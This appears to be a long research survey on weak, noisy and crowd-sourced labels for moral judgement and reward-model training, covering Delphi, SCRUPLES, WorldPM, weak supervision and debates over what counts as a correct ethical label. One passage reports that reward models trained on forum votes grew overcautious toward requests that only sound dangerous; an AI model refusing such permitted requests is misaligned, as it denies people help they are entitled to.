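| 1 | 28 | 79.2% |
| 5 | 140 | 84.3% |
| 25 | 700 | 85.7% |
| all 289 | 8,092 | 86.1% |

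The popularity-weighted rules reach 85.9% accuracy once the average ranking puts age first, drinking second and health third, and a handful of respondents could be enough to produce that order. This explains why Steed and Williams found that the weighted model learned much faster per respondent than the supervised one and levelled off at the same accuracy. The profile scores that Freedman and colleagues estimated from all 8,092 answers lead to the same 28 choices as the three weighted rules.

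A single rule can do slightly better than either. Steed and Williams give the example of choosing the younger patient and, if both are the same age, the one who drinks less. With general health added as a final tie-breaker, this rule matches the majority's choice in all 28 comparisons, without any training data.

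## Moral and preference data at larger scale

The kidney survey allows only 28 comparisons, so the classifier couldn't have learned anything new from a larger archive. Stories about what people did and answers written by chatbots have no such limit. Researchers have labelled large numbers of them using forum votes, word lists, simple rules and other models. Only some studies varied the amount of data, so the evidence on the effect of adding more is uneven.

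### Votes on who is in the wrong

On one Reddit forum, people describe something they did and ask whether they were in the wrong, and readers vote in the comments. In *SCRUPLES*, Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2021) turned 626,714 of these votes into labels for 32,766 anecdotes. A program searches each comment for the forum's abbreviations and counts the votes for five verdicts: the poster is in the wrong, the other person is, everybody is, nobody is, or readers need more information.

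The median anecdote has eight votes. Suppose 60% of the community would blame the author and 40% the other person. With eight votes, and ties settled by a coin toss, the majority label is wrong 29% of the time. Among anecdotes with the same split, these errors are random, so training on more anecdotes can average them out.

The test labels have the same problem, so Lourie and colleagues estimated how an ideal classifier would score if given the exact split of opinion on each anecdote. The table gives F1 averaged over the possible verdicts. The second task uses 10,000 pairs of briefly described actions, such as putting parsley on a roommate's eggs. Crowd workers chose the less ethical action in each pair.

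| | Anecdotes | Pairs of actions |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.302 | 0.783 |
| Human annotators | 0.490 | 0.804 |
| Ideal classifier | 0.707 | 0.846 |

The RoBERTa scores are out of date. Lourie and colleagues suspected that the model's difficulty with the anecdotes came mostly from following a long story rather than from judging the conduct in it, and language models have since become far better at reading comprehension.

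Training RoBERTa on the share of votes for each verdict, instead of on the majority verdict from the same votes, raised F1 on the development set from 0.278 to 0.346. All these scores are for the full training set of 27,766 anecdotes, so they don't show how much adding more anecdotes would help.

### Fifteen million pairs of forum answers

A *reward model* scores a chatbot's answers, and developers use the scores to train the chatbot. It learns from pairs of answers, with a label for the preferred one. The probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

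1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

and training raises this probability for the answer that the label favours.

Developers often pay people for these labels, but *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) used votes from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. Of two replies to the same question, the one with more net votes counts as preferred. The paper trained models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million of these pairs. The models saw each pair only once, so the curves show the combined effect of more data and longer training. The table describes how the test loss changed as the number of pairs grew.

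| Test | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting planted errors and irrelevant answers | Improves | Improves | Improves |
| Questions with a known answer, such as mathematics | No improvement | Improves on some, gets worse on others | Improves |
| Choices by chatbot users, trained annotators or GPT-4 | No improvement | No improvement | No improvement |
| Harmlessness of answers (RMB benchmark) | Improves | Levels off | Gets worse |

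On questions with known answers, the smallest model gained nothing from forum votes, but larger models did. Larger networks also gained more from extra data in the Instagram experiments, so a flat curve for a small model is weak evidence about the quality of the labels.

The last row is the closest to a moral test, and the largest model did worse on it with more data. A separate safety test may explain the decline. The models could still recognise answers to dangerous requests, but later in training they became too cautious about requests that only sound dangerous. Most of the pairs come from programming and mathematics sites, where voters have few chances to reward or punish this kind of caution.

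Early in training, the models relied partly on reply length as a shortcut. Voters slightly favour longer replies, and the models exaggerated this preference. At that stage, a model was right on 82% of pairs in which the longer reply had won, but only 57% of those in which the shorter one had. With more data, accuracy on the first group stayed about the same, while accuracy on the second rose with the logarithm of the number of pairs.

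Wang and colleagues think this may explain the flat curves in the third row. Chatbot users and GPT-4 also tend to choose longer answers, so a model that stops relying on length loses points on tests built from their choices. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the results on the trained annotators' choices don't improve with more data either, and correcting for length and formatting hardly changes them.

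The model's performance depended heavily on which forum the votes came from. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 800,000 pairs from a single forum scored 76.7% on the RMB benchmark with StackExchange, 66.1% with Quora and 59.5% with Reddit. Pairs separated by one or two votes were about as useful as pairs separated by more than ten.

Training on forum votes can also prepare a model for fine-tuning on more carefully chosen labels. The next table shows how many percentage points this preparation added when Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the 72-billion-parameter model on three preference datasets of different sizes.

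| Pairs for fine-tuning | Mathematics | Planted flaws (OffsetBias) | Chatbot users' choices | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | +7.2 | +6.6 | +1.9 | +0.9 |
| 100,000 | +5.4 | +0.8 | +1.8 | −1.1 |
| 800,000 | +3.7 | −0.4 | +0.8 | −0.5 |

The three datasets also differ in quality and subject, so size may not be the only reason for the decline. But the decline fits the crossovers found elsewhere, in which weak labels help most when other labels are scarce. On harmlessness, weak labels barely helped even when other labels were scarce.

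### Crowd judgements for comparison

The extra labels used to train Delphi, a model first released in 2021, were direct examples of the judgements it had to predict. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, journal version 2025) reports that the model was trained on 1.7 million moral judgements by crowd workers, mostly educated white Americans. Delphi learned, for example, that helping a friend is good and helping a friend spread fake news is bad.

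Delphi agreed with the crowd on 86.9% of new situations when trained on 0.1% of the data, fewer than 2,000 examples, and on 93.2% when trained on all of it. A thousand times as many labels therefore roughly halved the error, from 13.1% to 6.8%. If there were no standing bias, this would correspond to an exponent of about 0.1 in the learning-curve formula. If the excess error had fallen like 1/√n, more than nine tenths of the improvement would have come from the first tenth of the data. But Jiang and colleagues report steady improvement up to the full dataset, which points to a much slower rate.

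Delphi learned so much from so few labels partly because it started from a pretrained model with 11 billion parameters that had been further trained on common-sense questions. The variety of its examples also helped. Training on a mixture of bare actions ("speaking") and actions in context ("speaking loudly in a library") gave 89.7% accuracy, while training on a set seven times as large that contained only bare actions gave 87.1%.

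The same paper reports 79.5% for GPT-4 without examples. That comparison is also out of date, and it was not quite fair because Delphi had trained on judgements from the same collection as the test.

More human labels don't always help. In *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to recognise which moral concern a situation involves. The concerns come from moral foundations theory, which usually lists care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, but they merged these into two classes for this test. When they increased the training set from 1,000 to 210,000 examples, accuracy didn't improve on a dataset of everyday situations and improved only marginally on one of chatbot conversations. The same model kept improving on film-review sentiment.

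Their explanation is that situations with the same moral label can have almost nothing else in common. Kicking a child out of his own birthday party and hiding a drug habit from one's mother both count as subverting authority. In terms of the theory of weak-to-strong generalization, a new situation then has few neighbours with the same label, so the classifier has little to average over. This is plausible, but the learning curves are only for BERT. A model a hundred times larger, such as Delphi's, might group these situations more sensibly, and its curve might not be flat.

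### A moral word list

Alshomary, El Baff and colleagues (2022), in *The Moral Debater*, labelled arguments by moral concern without annotators. They started from short Reddit texts on eight topics, such as gun control and school uniforms. An earlier project had automatically marked the aspects of each text, such as "respect" or "obedience". They then used a lexicon that links concepts to the five moral foundations to assign the labels. After balancing the classes, they had 230,000 labelled texts.

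Two of the researchers checked 100 of the labels by hand. Both accepted 44 labels, only one accepted another 33, and both rejected the remaining 23. On average, each accepted about 60. Since they disagreed on about a third of the labels, much of the apparent label error is disagreement about what counts as an error.

The remaining errors are unlikely to be random, because the lexicon treats a word the same way each time. In one example from the paper, a sentence argues that abortion isn't murder because it is legal. The lexicon assigned it to care, although the argument is at least as much about the law. The labels are also correlated with topic. Authority accounts for 54% of the texts on legalising marijuana but 2% of those on nuclear energy. A classifier can therefore fit many labels by recognising the topic, which won't help with a topic it hasn't seen.

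Alshomary and colleagues tested their classifiers on 220 arguments that human annotators had labelled. Six BERT classifiers, each trained on a random sample of 50,000 texts labelled using the lexicon, reached an average F1 of 0.40, compared with 0.28 for one trained on tweets with moral labels. The tweets were a poor match for the test, so the comparison favours the lexicon. Nobody seems to have published a learning curve for the lexicon's labels, though the remaining lexicon-labelled texts would have been enough to start one.

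### Simple rules for preferred answers

*Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models* (Hauptvogel, Ostendorff and colleagues, 2024) varies the number of weak labels. Its labelling functions choose between two chatbot answers. Some pick the answer that is longer, is harder to read, has a less varied vocabulary, is more positive in tone or contains more numbers. Others look for phrases typical of good or bad answers, and for one dataset the researchers added lists of offensive and harmful words. They derived the rules from a sample with its original labels and merged the functions' votes with Snorkel's label model.

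They then hid most of the original labels in each dataset, replaced them with weak ones, and trained a reward model on both kinds together. HH-RLHF contains people's choices of the more helpful and less harmful answer. The two versions of UltraFeedback contain ratings by GPT-4. MT-Bench contains choices made mostly by graduate students, and its weak labels are for newly generated answers. The last three columns give F1, with the number of weak labels in brackets.

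| Dataset | Weak labels that are right | Original labels | Original only | With the best weak set | With all weak labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 53% | 1,448 | 53.1 | 54.1 (1,051) | 51.7 |
| HH-RLHF | 53% | 2,895 | 53.8 | 54.7 (2,432) | 52.2 |
| HH-RLHF | 53% | 7,236 | 56.1 | 56.0 (988) | 51.6 |
| HH-RLHF | 53% | 14,472 | 59.5 | 57.7 (956) | 52.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 57% | 968 | 58.1 | 60.8 (2,106) | 58.8 |
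| UltraFeedback | 57% | 2,419 | 61.4 | 63.4 (1,890) | 58.6 |
| UltraFeedback | 57% | 4,838 | 64.3 | 64.7 (476) | 58.3 |
| UltraFeedback, rescored | 64% | 1,146 | 65.1 | 68.3 (453) | 64.5 |
| UltraFeedback, rescored | 64% | 2,863 | 69.0 | 71.0 (323) | 65.3 |
| UltraFeedback, rescored | 64% | 5,726 | 71.6 | 73.5 (692) | 65.6 |
| MT-Bench | 68% (on original data) | 898 | 71.2 | 78.2 (16,622) | 76.0 |

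On the first three datasets, weak labels help less as the number of original labels grows. On HH-RLHF, the benefit disappears somewhere between 2,895 and 7,236 original labels. The gains in the table are probably a little too high, because the researchers tried 4 to 14 sizes of weak set each time, and the table shows the one that did best on the evaluation data.

The last column shows the standing bias. With all the weak labels, the reward model ends up about as accurate as the rules, however many original labels it also has. On HH-RLHF, about 130,000 extra pairs lower its accuracy from 59.5 to 52.1. A reward model can detect an answer's length and tone from the text, so it can copy these rules almost perfectly and has little room to become more accurate than they are.

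The smaller weak sets contain the labels with the highest confidence, so the experiment changes label quality along with quantity. The label model is also badly overconfident. In one HH-RLHF run, it was at least 90% confident about 67,176 of 137,484 pairs. If that confidence had been justified, about 70% or more of all its labels would have been right, but only 53% were. A likely cause is that some rules measure overlapping things. For example, longer answers repeat more words, so the length rule and the vocabulary rule often vote together without adding independent evidence.

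On MT-Bench, F1 didn't keep improving with more weak labels. It was 76.0 with both 6,049 and 24,160. The best result came from a large weak set, which makes MT-Bench look like an exception, but the evaluation set has only 386 pairs, so differences of 2 or 3 points between runs mean little. Hauptvogel and colleagues note that a language model can generate almost unlimited answers for labelling.

### Moral and preference labels made by models

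*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020) introduced ETHICS, a dataset of scenarios about justice, duty, virtue, utilitarianism and everyday moral intuitions. The dataset was meant to be large enough to test a pretrained model's understanding of ethics, but too small to teach a model ethics from scratch. Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin (2024), in *Is ETHICS about ethics?*, question whether it is a valid test.

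In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the performance gap across 22 language datasets, whose subjects included ethics. This figure describes the whole collection, so it may not hold for moral questions. Burns and colleagues also note that a strong model may reproduce human mistakes much more easily than a small model's mistakes, because its training data includes a great deal of human writing. That difference could matter when people supply the moral labels.

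*Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) later split the training data for everyday moral intuitions into two halves of 6,955 examples each, which limits how far a learning curve can extend. Nobody seems to have published a learning curve for ETHICS that keeps the teacher and student fixed and changes only the number of weak labels.

Newer models may not need many labels for the ETHICS dataset. In *An Evaluation of GPT-4 on the ETHICS Dataset*, Rodionov, Goertzel and Goertzel (2023) found that GPT-4 did much better than earlier models and improved further when the prompt included similar training examples. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so its results don't show how today's models score.

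A model can label preferences by applying written principles. In Constitutional AI, the best-known example, a language model compares answers against a list of principles. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 similarly rated answers for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. The "Original only" column of the table above therefore shows how F1 changes with more model-made labels. As their number grew from roughly 1,000 to 5,000, F1 rose by about 6 points on both versions of the dataset, and it was still rising at the end.

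However, the test labels also came from GPT-4. The curve shows how quickly a reward model learns to predict GPT-4's ratings, and it would rise the same way even if those ratings had a consistent flaw.

### Millions of pairs with and without curation

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, compared these two kinds of growth directly. They collected preference pairs from more than 40 public sources, many of them labelled by language models. In an early version of their dataset, adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve their initial reward model. When they curated the pairs first, performance kept rising as they added more. A model with 8 billion parameters, trained on about 290,000 curated pairs, outperformed the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion.

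The curation starts with people checking a small set of pairs using search engines and other tools. Language models then label pairs similar to those the current reward model gets wrong, with comparable human-labelled pairs in the prompt as examples. After eight rounds, the process runs without people. It keeps pairs whose existing label agrees with the reward model and has the language models relabel the rest.

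The human contribution was essential. In a test of the first round, filtering by language models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, which could be chance, while human curation raised it by 2.3 points over the starting model. Adding human-labelled examples to the language models' prompts raised the score by 0.9 points compared with leaving them out.

How people did the checking mattered as well. In a separate comparison, the starting model scored 71.0.

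| What the annotators had | Score |
|---|---|
| The conversation and two answers | 71.4 |
| The same, plus notes on the task and what a good answer needs | 72.1 |
| The full procedure, including search engines and other tools | 74.2 |

Reversing the labels of the discarded pairs and adding them back improved the reward model at every stage, and raised the final 8-billion-parameter model's average over seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6. The formula for random errors predicts this when more than half the labels are wrong, because the signal, 1 − 2e, is then negative and reversing the labels makes it positive. But the engineers have to know which labels to reverse, and here they learned this from the pairs that people had checked.

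## What counts as an error in an ethical label

Reversing a wrong label helps only if someone can tell that it is wrong. An engineer can usually check a film review's label by reading the review, but careful readers can agree on every fact about a moral choice and still disagree about its label.

There is a simple argument that this needn't matter. Rules of thumb such as "don't break promises" cost almost nothing to apply, and descriptions of human conduct are nearly unlimited. Each rule makes mistakes, but with enough cases a classifier should average them out and learn the judgement that the rules only approximate. The argument has five premises:

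1. Each case has a target judgement that the classifier should reach.
2. The rules do better than chance at reaching it.
3. The rules don't share their errors.
4. The end model can represent the target.
5. The unlabelled cases resemble those the classifier will meet in use.

A spam filter trained on keyword rules relies on the same premises. These premises are harder to check in ethics because nobody has an undisputed set of clean labels.

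### Predicting a judgement and making one

A classifier's target can be *descriptive* (what some group of people would say about a case) or *normative* (what is right). The first premise is easy to defend for a descriptive target, since researchers can ask people what they think.

Jiang and colleagues gave two reasons for choosing a descriptive target for Delphi. General principles are hard to apply when they conflict, as when someone lies to protect a loved one's feelings, and a model that learns from many people's verdicts depends less on the researchers' own values. They trace the method to the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 to collect many people's judgements about many cases and look for the pattern behind them.

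Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, reply that Delphi is not purely descriptive. A survey reports what share of respondents condemned an act, but Delphi also judges acts that nobody was asked about, and its output "It's wrong" is a prescription whatever its makers intended. Averaging people's guesses works for the weight of an ox, because a scale can confirm the answer, but Talat and colleagues consider it a category error to treat morality the same way. They point out that in parts of Europe most people hold prejudices against Roma, which a model trained on typical opinion could learn. Societies also revise their norms through open disagreement, and dissenters have nobody to argue with when a model outputs the average verdict.

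These criticisms concern the 2021 version of Delphi. In the 2025 journal version, Jiang and colleagues accept that a model of crowd opinion can reproduce the crowd's shared prejudices, and they publish its judgements without endorsing them. Their remedy is Rawls's later method, *reflective equilibrium*, in which one revises principles to fit firm judgements about cases and gives up judgements that conflict with better-supported principles. Delphi covers only the judgements about cases, so Jiang and colleagues also test hybrid systems that add top-down principles.

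This reply deals with prejudice if the added principles are good, but someone has to choose them, which brings back some of the researchers' discretion that the descriptive approach was meant to reduce. It also doesn't answer the point about debate. Talat and colleagues' argument has a gap too, because their Roma example assumes that a majority can be mistaken. The example therefore shows only that a survey may fail to measure the right answer to a moral question, not that there isn't one. If a survey does fail in this way, a classifier's excess error relative to the survey could shrink to zero while its standing bias relative to the right answer stayed the same.

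### Contested cases and careless answers

Even a purely descriptive target can be unclear, because people disagree. Lourie and colleagues conclude that many of their anecdotes are "naturally divisive", so a minority verdict needn't be a mistake, but a label model treats every disagreement as someone's error.

In one invented case, everyone thinks an act is wrong, but 40% of answers are careless slips. In another, 60% of people think the act is wrong, 40% think it is acceptable, and nobody slips.

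| | Clear case, careless answers | Contested case, careful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that call the act wrong | 60% | 60% |
| Chance that two people give the same answer | 52% | 52% |
| Chance that one person gives the same answer twice | 52% | 100% |

Asking more people makes the first two rows more precise without distinguishing the cases. Asking the same people again does distinguish them.

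In two studies of kidney allocation, people answered the same questions more than once. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) questioned groups of 30 and 82 people in up to ten sessions over two weeks. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) had 1,410 participants and repeated six scenarios within each session and across sessions. An answer that changes within a session is probably a slip, while one that changes between sessions and then stays the same may be a change of mind.

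Interviews can show such a change as it happens. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 20 people in the United States, who said which facts about a transplant patient should matter, then chose between patients in three pairs and explained why. Four changed their minds about whether a fact was relevant while reasoning about it. One had said a patient's working hours after the transplant shouldn't count, then used them as a sign of quality of life. Six expressed uncertainty about their decisions, and some of them said more information might change their answer.

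Twenty interviews can't show how common this is, and the researchers chose two of the three pairs because people in an earlier study had often changed their answers to them. But after these interviews, it's unclear whether the clean label is the opinion before the explanation or the one after it. A defender of the first premise can choose the later opinion and define the target as what people would say after reflection, but then ordinary survey answers are weak labels too.

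### Labels that answer a different question

The three kidney rules agreed with respondents 61% to 83% of the time, so rules of thumb can beat chance at predicting what people say. But the same label can be accurate for one question and biased for another. Delphi responded "It's bad" to "Drinking soy milk if I'm allergic to soy". Talat and colleagues object that this is health advice, not a moral judgement. Jiang and colleagues defend including a broad range of social norms because some psychologists doubt that there is a coherent line between moral norms and conventions, but this defence applies better to table manners than to allergies.

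A heuristic that checks the facts on which a norm depends seems safer. If a building bans aggressive dogs, an aggressive dog breaks the rule. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested whether people's judgements follow this logic. They invented a dress code, a school meal policy, a pet code and guidelines for online comments, each with three prohibited features. The pet code prohibited dogs that were large, poorly groomed or aggressive, according to the University of Toronto's summary of the study.

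One group of participants saw a picture or comment and said whether each of three features was present, without seeing the rule. The researchers counted a violation if a participant ticked any of the features. Another group saw the rule and said whether the item violated it. Each of the four collections had 2,000 items, and 20 people labelled each item in each condition.

The labels built from facts contained more violations in all four collections. The average gap was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and 15 to 20 points for meals and pets. On meals, the two groups' answers differed significantly for 38% of the pictures, and for 63% of the pictures where the fact labellers disagreed most with each other. Telling the fact labellers about the setting, for example that the clothes were for an office or school, didn't remove the difference.

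Balagopalan and colleagues then trained classifiers on each kind of label and tested them against direct judgements of violation. Using fact labels reduced accuracy about as much as adding 20–40% label noise or removing 50–95% of the data. Collecting two to twenty times as many fact labels would not necessarily make up the loss, because the classifier would learn the same excess of violations from more items labelled the same way. That excess remained even after averaging 20 people's answers had removed much of the random error.

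The researchers suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a verdict could harm someone. If so, part of the problem is that the boundary between the classes is in the wrong place, as with the pre-ticked form, and a modest number of direct judgements might correct it. They propose fine-tuning on such judgements as one remedy. They leave open whether it is better to find the facts first and apply the rule mechanically, or to judge first and then give reasons. Someone who prefers the mechanical method could say that the lenient labels are the wrong ones.

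When a label is meant to record what is actually right or wrong, we can't even be sure that a labelling rule beats chance. Talat and colleagues quote John Stuart Mill's observation that a belief nobody in one age can escape may look absurd to a later one. Rules written by defenders of slavery could have been right about most thefts and broken promises but wrong about nearly every case involving slaves. A rule's average accuracy can hide a group of cases that it almost always gets wrong.

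### A victim whom no rule counts

Rules from people with different backgrounds should have different blind spots, which is the best reason to expect them not to share errors. Jiang and colleagues also cite research in which philosophical intuitions were surprisingly stable across demographic groups. But the intuitions could be stable because people recognise the same truth or because they share the same mistake.

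Suppose a society writes three rules for judging how people treat one another, and none of them covers harm to servants. In one case in ten, a servant is the only victim, so the act is wrong but acceptable by the rules' own standard. Each rule matches that standard 80% of the time, with independent errors, and half of all acts are wrong by that standard.

The label model can't detect the omission however many unlabelled cases the engineer adds, just as it couldn't detect that rules were tracking a review's tone instead of its verdict. It estimates that each rule is 80% accurate, but the true figure is 74% when the cases with servants are counted. When all three rules label an act acceptable, the model gives that label a probability of 98%, whoever the victim is.

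An end model could label each act by a majority vote among the merged labels of similar acts. With more data, each vote would include more similar acts.

| Similar acts pooled | Error when a servant is the victim | Error in other cases | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% | 82% |
| 3 | 97% | 3% | 88% |
| 5 | 99% | 1% | 89% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 0% | 90% |

As data increases, the classifier becomes more accurate than its labels, but its decisions become worse for servants. With little data, it sometimes decides cases in their favour because of random label errors, and averaging removes these decisions along with its other mistakes. If the society that labelled the training data also labels the test set, measured accuracy will rise to 100%.

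Suppose a servant then adds a fourth rule, which counts everyone and is right 80% of the time. It disagrees with the other three more often than they disagree with each other, so the triplet formula estimates its accuracy at 74%. The formula still estimates the other three at 80%, although their true accuracy is 74%.

More servants could write rules, but how much influence they gained would depend on how the engineer combined the votes. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, analysed a method proposed for the Moral Machine data, which represents each person's preferences as a list of weights and averages the lists. In their simplified model, everyone within a group has the same preferences and cases vary evenly in every direction. One might expect a 30% minority to win 30% of its disputes with the majority. Their geometry gives it less:

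| Share of cases on which the groups agree | Disputes won by a 30% minority |
|---|---|
| 83% | 30% |
| 50% | 26% |
| 17% | 13% |

The minority's share is smallest when the groups disagree most. These figures are calculated on the assumption that everyone reports their preferences honestly. If people exaggerate to gain influence, the majority can always pull the average back to its own position, and whenever the outcome is stable, the majority wins every dispute. Collecting more answers from the same population doesn't change these results.

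Alternatives also have drawbacks. Taking the median of each weight lets the majority win every dispute, even when everyone is honest. Using the preferences of one randomly chosen person gives the 30% minority proportionate influence on average and no reason to lie, but leaves grave decisions to chance. Feffer and colleagues conclude that no voting method will reconcile conflicting values by itself, and that people also need ways to debate them.

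### A model flexible enough to learn the rules' mistakes

The next premise, that the end model can represent the target, fails for some simple models. Ten of the 20 people whom Keswani and colleagues interviewed used thresholds or otherwise transformed the facts about patients. One counted whether a patient had dependants but not how many, reasoning that losing a parent is terrible whether there is one child or two. Others thought dependants mattered only if they were young. A model that adds a fixed number of points for each fact can't represent either pattern.

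A large neural network can represent complicated moral distinctions, which is the natural defence of the premise that more unlabelled data improves the classifier. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) note in *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* that experiments often identify principles behind moral judgements that fail to generalize to situations where the principles conflict. This is a reason to prefer a flexible model, but they trained theirs on people's answers. When the labels come from heuristics, a network flexible enough to represent those distinctions can usually copy a keyword rule's mistakes too.

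Flexibility also can't supply missing facts. If the right verdict depends on whether a promise was made under threat, and the description leaves that out, a model can at best give the most likely verdict.

### Old cases, new cases and the reasons behind a verdict

An engineer can try to meet the last premise by collecting cases from the service where the classifier will be used. Delphi's makers instead aimed for broad coverage of everyday life. Talat and colleagues doubt that anyone could say what a representative sample of moral situations would contain, and note that several of the source datasets took much or all of their material from a single Reddit forum. The form of a case can also matter, and they cite an experiment in which people made different choices when reading a dilemma than when acting it out in virtual reality.

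A classifier's reasons matter because two sets of reasons can lead to the same verdicts on familiar cases but different verdicts on new ones. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) compared people's and language models' verdicts and reasons on 500 items from the ETHICS dataset. Three people judged each item and, for three of the five kinds of item, chose their reasons from fixed lists. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2, all since superseded, matched the majority verdict on 88–89% of items.

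Their reasons matched less well. For the first two rows of the table, the score is the number of principles both judges chose divided by the number either chose. For the other rows, it is the share of matching answers. The middle column also includes four smaller open models.

| Reasons compared | Two people | Person and model | Two leading models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles, everyday wrongs | 0.420 | 0.350 | 0.687 |
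| Principles, duties and excuses | 0.265 | 0.235 | 0.478 |
| What is wrong or right with an excuse | 0.632 | 0.537 | 0.767 |
| Why an expectation is fair or unfair | 0.727 | 0.648 | 0.760 |

The low scores in the middle column are less alarming when compared with the first column, because people often disagreed with one another about the reason too. The kind of reason chosen is better evidence that the models differ from people. When judging excuses, people most often chose "irrelevant" (38% of the time), while the leading models chose "morally wrong" 57% of the time. For example, one item asks whether drivers are supposed to pay cash at a toll booth, and the excuse is "No because I stole this car." All three people and every model rejected the excuse, but two of the people called it irrelevant, while every model called it morally wrong.

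In another item, someone who is due to walk the dog gives the excuse that they walked him yesterday. The human annotators all rejected this as irrelevant, but one of the smaller models accepted it. The model may have accepted it because it was checking for wrongdoing and found none, but one item isn't enough to establish that. Machidon and colleagues also caution that the reasons a model gives may not be what produced its verdict. There were only five human annotators, from a broadly Central European background.

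If every bad excuse in an archive mentioned a crime, the labels would fit equally well whether excuses were judged by their relevance or by whether they mention a crime. Adding more such excuses wouldn't help the classifier learn one rule rather than the other. The engineer would need irrelevant excuses that don't mention a crime, labelled by people who notice the difference.

### Quick judgements as weak labels for slow ones

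If the target is what people would say after reflection, the engineer needs some reflective judgements to train on or test against. *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) compares a language model's raw pretraining text to a society's initial moral intuitions. It compares the human preferences used in later training to *considered judgements*, Rawls's term for judgements that have survived some scrutiny. The second comparison is generous to preference data, much of which consists of quick choices between two answers. *Justice After Identity* (2026) suggests that language models could help people reflect by finding counterexamples and inconsistencies, but warns that fluent moral language does not prove a model is reliable.

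Considered judgements take time to collect, so Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, tried to predict them from a few slow judgements and many quick ones. In one task, people estimated without looking anything up whether a quantity was above or below a given number, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms. In the other, they judged whether a politician's statement was true, and they could search the web. Participants gave a probability within 15 or 30 seconds, then could revise it twice, with up to about four minutes in total for estimates and eight for political statements. More than 800 people gave about 25,000 judgements.

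Most of the slow judgements were hidden during training to imitate a small budget. The table shows the mean squared error of a method that predicts each person's hidden slow judgements by pooling everyone's answers to the same question.

| Slow judgements kept for training | Estimates | Political statements |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.098 | 0.123 |
| 10% | 0.107 | 0.126 |
| 3% | 0.114 | 0.127 |
| Always predicting 50% | 0.138 | 0.137 |

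With 3% of the slow judgements, the method kept more than half of its advantage over always predicting 50%. The table doesn't show how much the quick judgements contributed, because it has no result for the 3% of slow judgements alone.

The experiment also illustrates that predicting people's answers is different from being right. A predictor that always gave the true answer with full confidence had errors of 0.216 and 0.242, much worse than always predicting 50%, because people are often unsure or mistaken even after several minutes.

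Evans and colleagues call their dataset a poor test of the idea. Slow judgements were more accurate than quick ones, but by less than they had hoped, and differences between people were hard to tell from noise. With fewer than 2,500 questions per task, their models couldn't learn to tell from the wording which questions were hard. The method in the table ignores the wording, so it can't predict judgements about a question that nobody has answered. Today's language models could probably make far better use of the wording. *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments* (2018), a set of slides about the project, adds that a system optimized for quick judgements may at first also do well when measured against slow ones, but later diverge from them.

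Neither task was about ethics, but the researchers note that the method doesn't require questions with factual answers. The engineer could collect quick verdicts on many moral cases and slow verdicts on the few where reflection seems most likely to change the answer. The theory of clean labels suggests that a few hundred slow verdicts could correct a simple, recurring mistake in the quick ones if reflection exposes it. In the society that ignores servants, more time to think might not change people's verdicts unless someone raised the principle that everyone's suffering counts, or the engineer also asked the servants.
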